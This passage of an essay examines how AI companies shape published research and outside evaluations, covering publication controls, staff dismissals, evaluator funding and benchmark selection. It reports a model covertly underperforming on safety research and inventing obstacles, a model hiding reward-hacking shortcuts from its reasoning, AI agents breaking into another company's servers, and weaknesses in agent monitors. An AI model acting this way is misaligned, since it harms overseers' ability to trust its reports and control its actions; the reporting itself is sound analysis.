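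Outsiders know about most of these rules only because employees talked to reporters, and even the employees may be unsure of them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 partly because so many people reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on subjects he cared about. Two years later, shortly after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to state clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations.

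A contract can also limit what a researcher says outside her papers. Many employees at DeepMind in London had to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, and dozens joined an internal discussion about these agreements in 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports doubts about whether Google would or legally could enforce them. One employee thought they worked by intimidation anyway. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. Researchers want it to change the old contracts too. That change would matter to a professor who returns to her university after two years at DeepMind, since she may want to discuss Google's models in a lecture or an interview that no company reviewer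 will see.

### Why companies publish interpretability research

Companies still publish a great deal of interpretability research. In December 2026 Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts on interpretability and 50 on alignment. Companies publish this work partly because rivals cannot learn how to train a model from an explanation of how a finished one works. Publishing also attracts researchers and supports a company's claim to take safety seriously. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* gives the company's motto as "show, don't tell" and describes a steady stream of safety research intended to be useful to everyone in AI. In the terms of Yue's model, an interpretability project often has high value to both science and the company.

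Anthropic, however, does not consider any area of research automatically safe to publish. In 2023 it said that it weighed each release's benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up AI development, and formally reviewed difficult cases. Interpretability research can carry this risk. That year a Stanford laboratory published Hyena, a design intended to let models handle much longer texts with less computation, and credited interpretability research with inspiring it. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could reasonably regret that the interpretability research was published.

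When a company says it is withholding research for safety reasons, outsiders find the claim hard to assess, because the company can't explain in detail what it is withholding without giving it away. A company worried about competitors would also withhold the research. A university could ask for an independent scientist to read the work in confidence and confirm the reason. A company sincere about safety should find this easier to accept than one protecting a product.

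Even when a company publishes everything about an interpretability study, other people may be unable to repeat it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated patterns associated with Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas patterns with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Anyone with an account could check that the model said "Austin", but finding or replacing the Texas patterns required access to its weights.

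Outsiders also could not check how typical the example was. The researchers disclosed that their method had given them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Without that disclosure, readers could have concluded from a series of successful examples that the method nearly always works.

Open models let outside researchers check some company research. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of several hundred sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that people can work out what each one means. In 2025 Anthropic released software that applies the kind of tracing it had done on Claude to open models such as Gemma and Meta's Llama. A university group can use these tools to test a company's method,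 but it still can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude. A method that works on a small open model may also fail on a much larger one.

Anthropic has also released a dataset, described on its *Societal Impacts* page, for outside researchers studying how people use Claude. The dataset helps with the shortage of data on everyday use, although the company decided what to include.

Professors with company ties often choose open models themselves. Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg have both held Harvard professorships while working at Google. In 2023 they published *Inference-Time Intervention* with Harvard colleagues, including the doctoral student Kenneth Li. The paper describes how to make a model answer more truthfully by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. It lists Harvard as the authors' affiliation, and its main model was Meta's LLaMA. This is proper, since researchers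 normally list the institution where they did the work, but a reader who had never heard of Viégas or Wattenberg would not learn from the author list that either had a connection with Google.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) names Google among its authors' affiliations. Mor Geva, now a professor at Tel Aviv University, worked at Google at the time, and her co-author Amir Globerson listed both Google and Tel Aviv University. They studied how a model retrieves a fact it has learned, using GPT-2 and GPT-J, which were both made outside Google and free to download.

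In both cases, a university group with enough computing power could have repeated the work without asking Google for anything. This is good for readers, but it weakens the argument that interpretability researchers need company jobs to get access to models. The argument still holds for work on Gemini itself, and two papers are too few to show how often professors with dual appointments use secret models.

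### Unfavourable results that companies have published

Companies do sometimes publish results that disappoint or embarrass them. In March 2025, shortly before the Financial Times story, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly at a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Linear probes, a much simpler and older method, worked better. The team said it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, only months after releasing hundreds of them in Gemma Scope.

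Many scientists never publish a failure of this kind, so the team deserves credit for reporting theirs, which saved other researchers from wasting their time. But the report is weak evidence about how DeepMind treats bad news in general, because Google was not selling sparse autoencoders and publication did the company little harm.

Google's disclosure of October 2026 is more impressive. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which Google meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Afterwards the model mentioned shortcuts less often in its reasoning, but more often took them without mentioning them.

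Outsiders would probably never have discovered this error, because they cannot watch Google train a model. Disclosing its own mistake was useful to competitors, who could avoid repeating it, and also helped Google explain why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google understood the problem and had a policy to prevent it, which made it easier to publish than a fault in a current product that nobody knows how to fix.

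OpenAI has also published unwelcome findings, including some in economics, where former employees say it has become more guarded. Fortune's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026) describes a company report that found no correlation between a business's use of AI and its revenue per employee. A graph in the report showed that total use by business customers was almost flat from October to December 2025. OpenAI did not draw attention to these results.

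These examples show that companies let some unfavourable results be published, but not that unfavourable results are as likely to be published as favourable ones. If they are less likely, the public record is skewed in the companies' favour.

### How accurate papers can give a misleading picture

Suppose a company's researchers complete 20 sound studies of its models, ten with favourable results and ten with unfavourable ones. The company releases nine of the favourable studies and four of the unfavourable ones.

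| | Completed | Published | Chance of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable studies | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Unfavourable studies | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Share that is favourable | 50% | 69% | |

A reader who finds all 13 papers will see that nine of them, or 69%, favour the company. Although every paper is accurate, that reader will have a much better opinion of the models than someone who has read all 20.

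The general rule is easiest to state with odds:

published odds = true odds × (chance of publishing a favourable study / chance of publishing an unfavourable one)

The true odds here are 10 to 10, or 1. The company is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as likely to publish a favourable study as an unfavourable one, so the published odds are 2.25 to 1, or 69%. A reader who knew this ratio could divide the published odds by it to recover the true odds, but readers can't calculate it because they see only the published papers.

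Defenders of the company in this example could point to four unfavourable papers and correctly say that it publishes bad news, just as one can cite Google's disclosure of October 2026. Such papers show that unfavourable results have some chance of publication, but that chance could still be far lower than for favourable ones.

The rule also helps to distinguish between companies' reasons for withholding research. If a company kept back half of its studies to protect its methods, regardless of their results, readers would have 10 papers instead of 20, but about 50% would still be favourable. Researchers would lose a lot of knowledge, but their picture of the models wouldn't be distorted. A rule against publishing unfavourable comparisons with rivals does distort that picture, even if it affects very few papers. DeepMind reportedly withheld research for both reasons, and withholding unfavourable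 comparisons is the more serious problem for anyone trying to judge Gemini.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues think this kind of selection is already common in research on technology, though most of their examples concern social media. Facebook employees have published studies suggesting that its features help people grieve, live longer and vote. These findings may all be true, but they cover only some of the product's effects. In another study, Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from Facebook about a measure that failed. They suspect the company had tried other measures before finding one that seemed to work, but they have no internal records to prove it.

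One common remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they begin. This makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. It works less well if a company already has the data, because the company could run 20 analyses in private and preregister only the ten that look promising. The public record would then show ten plans and ten papers, with no sign of the other ten analyses.

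A registered report goes further, because the journal reviews the study plan and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. Bak-Coleman and his co-authors point out that a company could still look at the results before deciding whether to submit the plan. The journal would then have promised to publish studies the company had already selected.

Researchers may also depart from a preregistered plan. Meta worked with academics on studies of the 2020 American election, and one of the papers disclosed about three dozen changes to the plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research. The reviewers and editors had not known about these measures, so they could not consider whether the platform had unusually little harmful content during the study.

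The choice of statistical test can also bias the published record. In one study of well-being, Meta's researchers counted a benefit as significant if a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. The election studies used a stricter method that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Under that method, a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform was not significant, though its adjusted figure of 7.6% would have passed the 10% test. The stricter method was a sound choice for a study with many outcomes, but using a stricter standard for possible harms than for benefits is open to objection.

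Outsiders can check claims about a public chatbot more easily than claims about Facebook's feed, because they need the company's cooperation to run their own experiments on the feed. But AI researchers rarely preregister their studies, so AI companies don't yet need to find a way to avoid preregistration.

Bak-Coleman and his co-authors want journals to require approval from an independent ethics board for company research on people, perhaps combined with registration. This would help show how many of the studies a company starts go unpublished. It would not cover most evaluations and interpretability studies, which test a model and involve no human subjects. A university could fill some of this gap by asking professors with dual appointments to log every evaluation before it starts, in confidence if necessary. The company could still block a paper, but someone outside it would know that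 the study had taken place.

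## Whether company-paid researchers can evaluate their company's models

Evaluators with the most access to a company's models are usually the ones the company has the most power over. A company shows unreleased models only to people who have signed a contract, which normally gives the company some say in what they publish. Evaluators without a contract can publish what they like, but they can study only the product available to every other customer.

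The people or organisations evaluating a company's models can be its employees, academics with a company post or grant, outside evaluators (separate organisations that test the models) or outsiders who use only the public product. The table gives posts and grants separate rows because a grant usually leaves a professor much freer than a post does, though individual contracts differ.

| Evaluator | What they can see | Who can stop publication | What they stand to lose |
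|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Unreleased models, training records, internal incidents | The company | Job, shares, good references |
| Academic with a company post | Much the same, for work at the company | The company, for anything that uses its models or data | Part of a salary, shares, access for herself and her students |
| Academic with a company grant | Usually the public product | Normally nobody, unless the grant agreement says otherwise | The next grant |
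| Outside evaluator with company access | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company, for its confidential material and sometimes for the whole report | Access to the next model |
| Outsider | The public product | Normally nobody | Very little |

Suppose some users begin to believe that strangers are following them, and a chatbot encourages the belief. An outsider can show this with an ordinary account and a few dozen invented conversations, but can't find out whether the company knew about the problem before release or whether its next model is worse. An employee could find out both, but would need permission to tell anyone.

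A professor who works half time at the company is in much the same position as a full-time employee with regard to anything she learns there, but she still has a university salary if the company dismisses her.

### What employees can find out

Employees sometimes find faults that outsiders wouldn't think to look for. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) began after the company's staff noticed that the GPT-6 Astra model sometimes abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles when they used it for safety research.

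OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research on making models more capable. Astra did not tell users that its work was worse. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to Astra's ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that for many of them, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company did not find the exact cause.

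In October, Google disclosed a training error that it understood. OpenAI reported an unexplained fault in a recent model, which must have been harder to publish, since the company wants customers to trust its models with research. An outsider with access to Astra could have run similar tasks, but would first have needed a reason to suspect the problem. She also couldn't have shown, as OpenAI did, that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. That comparison requires earlier versions of the model, which companies rarely release.

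Anthropic has also published assessments that count against it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (Misaligned models pursue aims their developers did not intend.) The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses.

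So company employees can evaluate their company's models honestly, and the company will sometimes publish what they find. But the employees in these cases had their employer's approval. It is much less clear what happens to an employee who wants to tell outsiders more than the company wants to.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 1 October, reporting an allegation that they had passed confidential material to an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) was more cautious, saying that the outside group may have received some of the material.

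OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company did not say what information was involved.

The researchers denied mishandling information. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he had received no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According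 to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both sides could be right about some of the facts. An employee may have permission to talk to METR and still send it something that company policy forbids, or the policy may be so unclear that the employee reasonably thinks the message is allowed. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, if either did, without seeing the messages and the rules that applied at the time. OpenAI has not published the messages, and the researchers would risk a further breach by publishing them.

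The dismissals could make OpenAI's evaluations less credible even if they were entirely justified. The three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. An evaluator like METR depends on employees who will mention that a chart leaves something out or that another team has better data. Employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less, and METR may never learn what they left out.

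OpenAI continued to work with METR, however. On 22 October METR announced in its *Updates* the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new vulnerabilities. The test may have been arranged before the dismissals, but OpenAI still let METR publish an unflattering result soon afterwards.

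### Economists who study their employer's effect on jobs

Company economists evaluate the effects of AI on work and wages, and many of the best known are professors on leave. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) names Chad Jones and Anton Korinek, who are at Anthropic, and Alexander Imas, who went to Google from the University of Chicago. All three had studied the possible economic benefits of very advanced AI before they joined, so their new jobs can't explain their earlier optimism.

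Governments and journalists pay attention to this research. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Google published a report the same day concluding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated that conclusion in their headlines.

Google's finding may be correct, but records of how people use AI are a poor way to find out who has lost a job. They include a translator who asks a chatbot to check a sentence, but not one whose clients have stopped calling. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that usage data won't show that an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker, but that watching a company redesign its whole workflow will. Even an honest economist at an AI company could therefore give a misleading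 answer by using the company's data.

Companies may also stop unwelcome papers. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. He would not name the companies, so nobody can check his claim. Carson chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies, so he is unlikely to invent complaints about the industry, though he has interests of his own.

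Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's research institute, says its work helps "produce better data for the world" even when the findings are bad news about AI. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation concerned with AI's effect on workers, is confident that the economists at Google and Anthropic will push to release more data. She is more worried about losing them as public commentators, since few other people both understand the technology and have the public's trust.

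An economist on leave has a university job to return to, so she can resign over a blocked paper without being left unemployed. Until she resigns, she is a company employee like any other. Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI in July 2026, and Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert. That description clarifies whom he represents, but he still has a conflict of interest, as any employee would, when the task force discusses something that affects Anthropic, whatever he advises.

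Academics with no company job may have a weaker form of the same conflict. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had some idea of a future working for Anthropic. Casper has publicly said he will never work for a large technology company, but would accept AI companies' money if it came through a third party. A stated refusal like his removes one reason for doubt and is easy to check.

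### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Some evaluators who don't work for an AI company still receive money from it. Epoch AI, a research institute, announced a test of advanced mathematics called FrontierMath in November 2024. Its problems were unpublished so that models could not have learned the answers from the web. In December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored 25.2%, compared with 2% for the best earlier model.

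Epoch AI's paper on the FrontierMath test did not at first mention that OpenAI was paying for the test. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a footnote when it updated the paper for the fifth time. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most of them assumed that only Epoch AI would have the answers.

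Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of the complaint. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had access to the problems and solutions except for a small set that Epoch AI was still preparing. The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the sponsor. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open with them.

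Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If its researchers have ten versions of a model and can mark each one's answers, they can release the version that does best on those problems. The score would then overstate how well the model does on new problems.

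Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other 250, this would suggest that the company had gained from seeing the answers. The comparison can only detect a large advantage, though. For a model that gets about 25% of the problems right, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.067,

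or 6.7 percentage points. A gap smaller than about 13 points (twice the standard error) could easily be due to chance, even if the two sets of problems are equally hard. For a model that had scored 25%, that is half the score.

Another part of the contract, which left Epoch AI free to test any model on FrontierMath and publish the result, proved more useful. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, which scored only about 10%. The result showed that the o3 customers could buy was worse at mathematics than the announcement suggested. It did not show that the December figure was false, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

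Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors, before they started work, who the sponsors were and what access they had to data, and to publish the same information without being asked. Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The largest is $22.7 million for general support, given by the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Funding on this scale should make it easier for Epoch AI to refuse a sponsor who wants to stay anonymous.

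### Free use of models

Some evaluators refuse money from AI companies but accept free use of the companies' models. In August 2026, after the auditing organisation AVERI had examined Google DeepMind, Varun Godbole asked on X whether DeepMind was a paying client. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who works at AVERI, answered that AVERI had done the work without compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He pointed to AVERI's policy, which rules out cash from leading AI companies and their executives but allows credits for using models. Six companies, including DeepMind, provide such credits.

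METR says on its website that no AI company has funded it, but that it uses "significant free tokens" from AI companies. Tokens are the small pieces of text that companies count to measure and charge for the use of a model. Donations pay for most of METR's work, and it can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office.

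Free tokens are worth money, so they are effectively a contribution from the company. An evaluator that was short of money and depended on them might well hesitate to offend the company. But METR is no longer short of money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could presumably pay for a great deal of ordinary use if a company withdrew its free tokens.

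METR can't buy access to unreleased models or companies' confidential safety reports. A company that wanted to punish METR would refuse it this access, so METR would gain little independence by paying for its tokens. For any evaluator that specialises in what the public can't see, access is a more serious source of dependence than free tokens.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, by the critic SE Gyges (2026), argues that METR is not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

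Friendships are another concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for financial auditors. METR also employs Tom Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI after criticising how the company used his team's work. Past jobs and friendships could bias an evaluator for or against a company, and both will always be common in a small field.

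Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) set out the company's standard that evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part, but its operational independence is more doubtful because it could not do its most important work on Anthropic without the company's cooperation. The same would be true of any other evaluator unless a law gave it a right of access.

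### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The terms on which METR tests models have improved a good deal since it began, as the table shows. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit, because it had no right to disclose what it found.

| METR's work | The company's power over publication | What readers learned about missing material |
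|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | A non-disclosure agreement covered all the findings | METR could not disclose its findings |
| Evaluation of GPT-5 (2025) | Some details came out before publication | A METR researcher listed the main cuts and said they had not affected the conclusions |
| Risk report on four companies (early 2026) | Each company approved which of its non-public evidence appeared | METR noted in the report where missing information mattered |
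| Review of Anthropic on misalignment (October 2026) | Anthropic could veto or cut the review | METR said Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic could cut non-public information | METR described the important cuts |

The October review is a good test of whether evaluators will criticise a company that can block their report. In August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using the confidential version of Anthropic's report.

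Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that appeared only in the confidential version led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

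Readers of the public report can't check that last judgement because they can't see the examples. But it is fairly persuasive, since METR had nothing obvious to gain by it. An evaluator anxious to keep its access could have left the sentence out, and nobody outside Anthropic would have noticed. Jurkovic and colleagues also stated that they made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion. METR had already criticised the company in May, when it published a review arguing that Anthropic's previous report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

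Anthropic's veto over publication is still a weakness. The company did not use it, but if it had, the public would probably have seen no review at all. A reader who looks only at published reviews sees only those the company allowed.

In November METR had much better access. Anthropic had given six of its staff company equipment and a place to work so they could examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible for research on speeding up AI development, but readers cannot tell how many of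 the cuts it explains.

The access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the confidential version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

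The public statement's risk estimate was accurate, but the statement still left a misleading impression. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that judgements based on secret evidence are enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because everyone agrees on how to add them up. When experts disagree about what the evidence means, other experts need to see it. METR says that much of the evidence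 removed from its November assessment had several plausible interpretations, which strengthens Cotra's argument in that case.

### Critics at rival companies

An outsider who needs nothing from a company can still have an interest in the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. Users type in a question and choose between answers from two anonymous models (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). Their votes produce a score for each model.

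Chatbot Arena allowed a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the effect and found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the scale Chatbot Arena uses, the expected share of votes for a model that leads another by *d* points is

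1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Users can be expected to prefer a model with a 100-point lead about 64% of the time. This is a large advantage, since two equally good models would get 50% each.

Part of the gain comes from luck. Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best of the ten will score, on average, about 31 points above the model's true level. The researchers also entered versions of their own on the real ranking and confirmed that several attempts could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

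Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which sells language models in competition with the companies the paper criticised. Cohere stood to benefit if customers took its rivals' scores less seriously. Other authors were at universities, including Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who joined Meta the following year. A list of the authors' interests would therefore have been out of date within 15 months.

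The organisers of Chatbot Arena replied that they had announced their policy on private testing in 2024, and that the simulation was flawed. They argued that if a company's ten versions differ in quality, the company is choosing a better model and not just a lucky score. This is a fair objection to the 100-point figure, but it doesn't apply to identical copies.

Readers can judge most of this dispute without deciding whether Cohere's researchers were biased. Anyone with a computer can repeat the simulation, and the organisers of the ranking could correct the count of private tests from their own records. Rivals also have reason to look for faults that a company's friends would overlook. DeepMind reportedly held back papers on weaknesses in other companies' models to avoid seeming hostile, which deprived readers of useful criticism.

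### How to recognise a credible evaluation

Readers can't see an evaluator's motives, but they can ask about the terms of the work, such as whether the evaluator fixed the test plan in advance. For a chatbot, the plan should name the version, the questions, the number of attempts and the standard for passing. For example, if Meta had declared how many versions it was testing on Chatbot Arena, readers could have made some allowance for luck in the best score.

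The evaluator also needs a right to publish, agreed before anyone knows the result. A company can reasonably ask for a few weeks to look for trade secrets or fix a security flaw, as long as it can't veto the conclusions. The right should cover the circumstances of the work, such as who funded it, as well as the scores. Epoch AI could publish o3's results whenever it liked, but for months it could not say who had paid for the test.

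If the company removes anything, the evaluator should state what kind of material is missing, whether the conclusions depend on it, and who asked for the cut. METR did this in November. A reader who knows that most of the important evidence is missing can treat the conclusion as expert opinion and give it less weight than a result she can check.

Having others repeat the tests is the hardest condition to meet, because the evaluators with the best access are the hardest to check. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Where a company can't publish its evidence, it could let another evaluator examine the same material. Carly Tryens of AVERI favours secure enclaves, in which outsiders can run tests without the company handing everything over. Brundage has suggested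 that the industry could pay for audits through a common pool, which would help most if someone other than the company chose the auditor.

A professor who works half time at Google can meet all these conditions if she is willing to forgo some of the resources Google could give her. She can file a plan with her university, test the public version of Gemini from a university account, and publish the questions with the results. Her employment contract may still cover the work, so she should get Google to agree beforehand that it has no veto. A colleague with no company ties can then repeat the test. Readers should treat her findings about unreleased models as they would any other Google employee's.

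## Whether disclosing company ties is enough

Readers can take a professor's job at Google into account only if they know about it. The usual way to tell them is a disclosure statement, which appears in or with a paper and lists its authors' employers, funding, shares and other relevant ties. Many people on both sides of the debate over dual appointments would accept this as the main remedy.

The case for relying on disclosure is good. A journal that refused papers by authors with company ties would lose nearly all research on unreleased models. A disclosure statement takes only a few lines and does not imply wrongdoing. Readers can then decide how much the tie matters for a particular claim, and editors can look for a reviewer without one. Even severe critics of company influence want to keep the collaborations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they are not calling for "an absolute firewall",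 because companies have data that academics could not otherwise get.

All this assumes that authors declare their ties and that readers make good use of what they learn.

### What the list of authors reveals

Bosten and Kleinberg counted how often authors listed a company affiliation under their papers' titles. They examined 58,687 papers published from 2000 to 2024 in the conferences, workshops and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main association for language processing. At least one author listed a company on 16,226 of them, or 27.65%. The yearly share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Company authors appeared most often at the most prestigious conferences. At EMNLP, one of the two largest, 35% of papers had one, compared with 18% at workshops.

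Bosten and Kleinberg say that all these papers contain a conflict of interest, but that description fits some papers better than others. About nine in ten had both company and non-company authors. Such a team might be two Google employees and three Berkeley students, none of whom has two employers.

A bigger problem is that the 27.65% includes only ties that authors had already made public, so it doesn't show how many they left out. If a professor lists only her university, the method can't detect that she consults for Google one day a week, owns its shares or left the company last year.

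Readers who look only at the acknowledgements will find even fewer ties. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 11% of papers at ACL's main conference and EMNLP from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. Bosten and Kleinberg, who studied a longer period, found company authors on about a third of the papers at the same two conferences.

### What the conferences ask for

Scientific journals commonly require authors to declare competing interests, but AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where the rules are looser. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote in early 2025, the ACL did not require authors to make a conflict-of-interest statement. They thought this odd, since the same people have to make one when they publish in a journal. They suggested that authors give the nature of any conflict in a short statement or checkbox when they submit a paper.

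The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) told authors in its 2025 paper template that accepted papers can, and usually should, include acknowledgements, which typically thank funding agencies and corporate sponsors. These acknowledgements will disclose some grants but are unlikely to disclose shares or consulting contracts, because people don't usually thank a company for those.

NeurIPS, another of the largest AI conferences, requires much more disclosure. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* requires authors whose papers are accepted to disclose all funding and competing interests that could create a conflict of interest. They must report outside support for any aspect of the work, including staff and data, received in the 36 months before submission. A professor who did the research partly on Google's payroll but listed only Berkeley as her affiliation would presumably have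 to mention Google.

But authors add the disclosure statement only after NeurIPS has accepted the paper. Under the 2020 rule, reviewers and area chairs (the senior researchers who supervise them) would not see it, because reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper. This is a sensible way to prevent favouritism, but it also means that the people deciding whether to accept an evaluation of Gemini are not told that an author works for Google.

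NeurIPS already collects much of this information. Under its 2026 handbook, every author needs an online profile with up-to-date affiliations, and the conference can reject a paper without review if a profile is out of date. It uses the profiles to avoid assigning papers to the authors' colleagues for review. It could presumably also print each author's current employers beside an accepted paper, which would reveal most dual appointments without relying on authors to remember to disclose them.

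### Ties that authors leave out

The best evidence on undisclosed ties comes from research on social media, where academics depend on companies for data much as AI researchers depend on them for models. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records on each of the 1,210 authors for jobs at Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, funding from those companies, and papers written with their employees. They counted a tie only if it fell within the three to five years the journal asks about.

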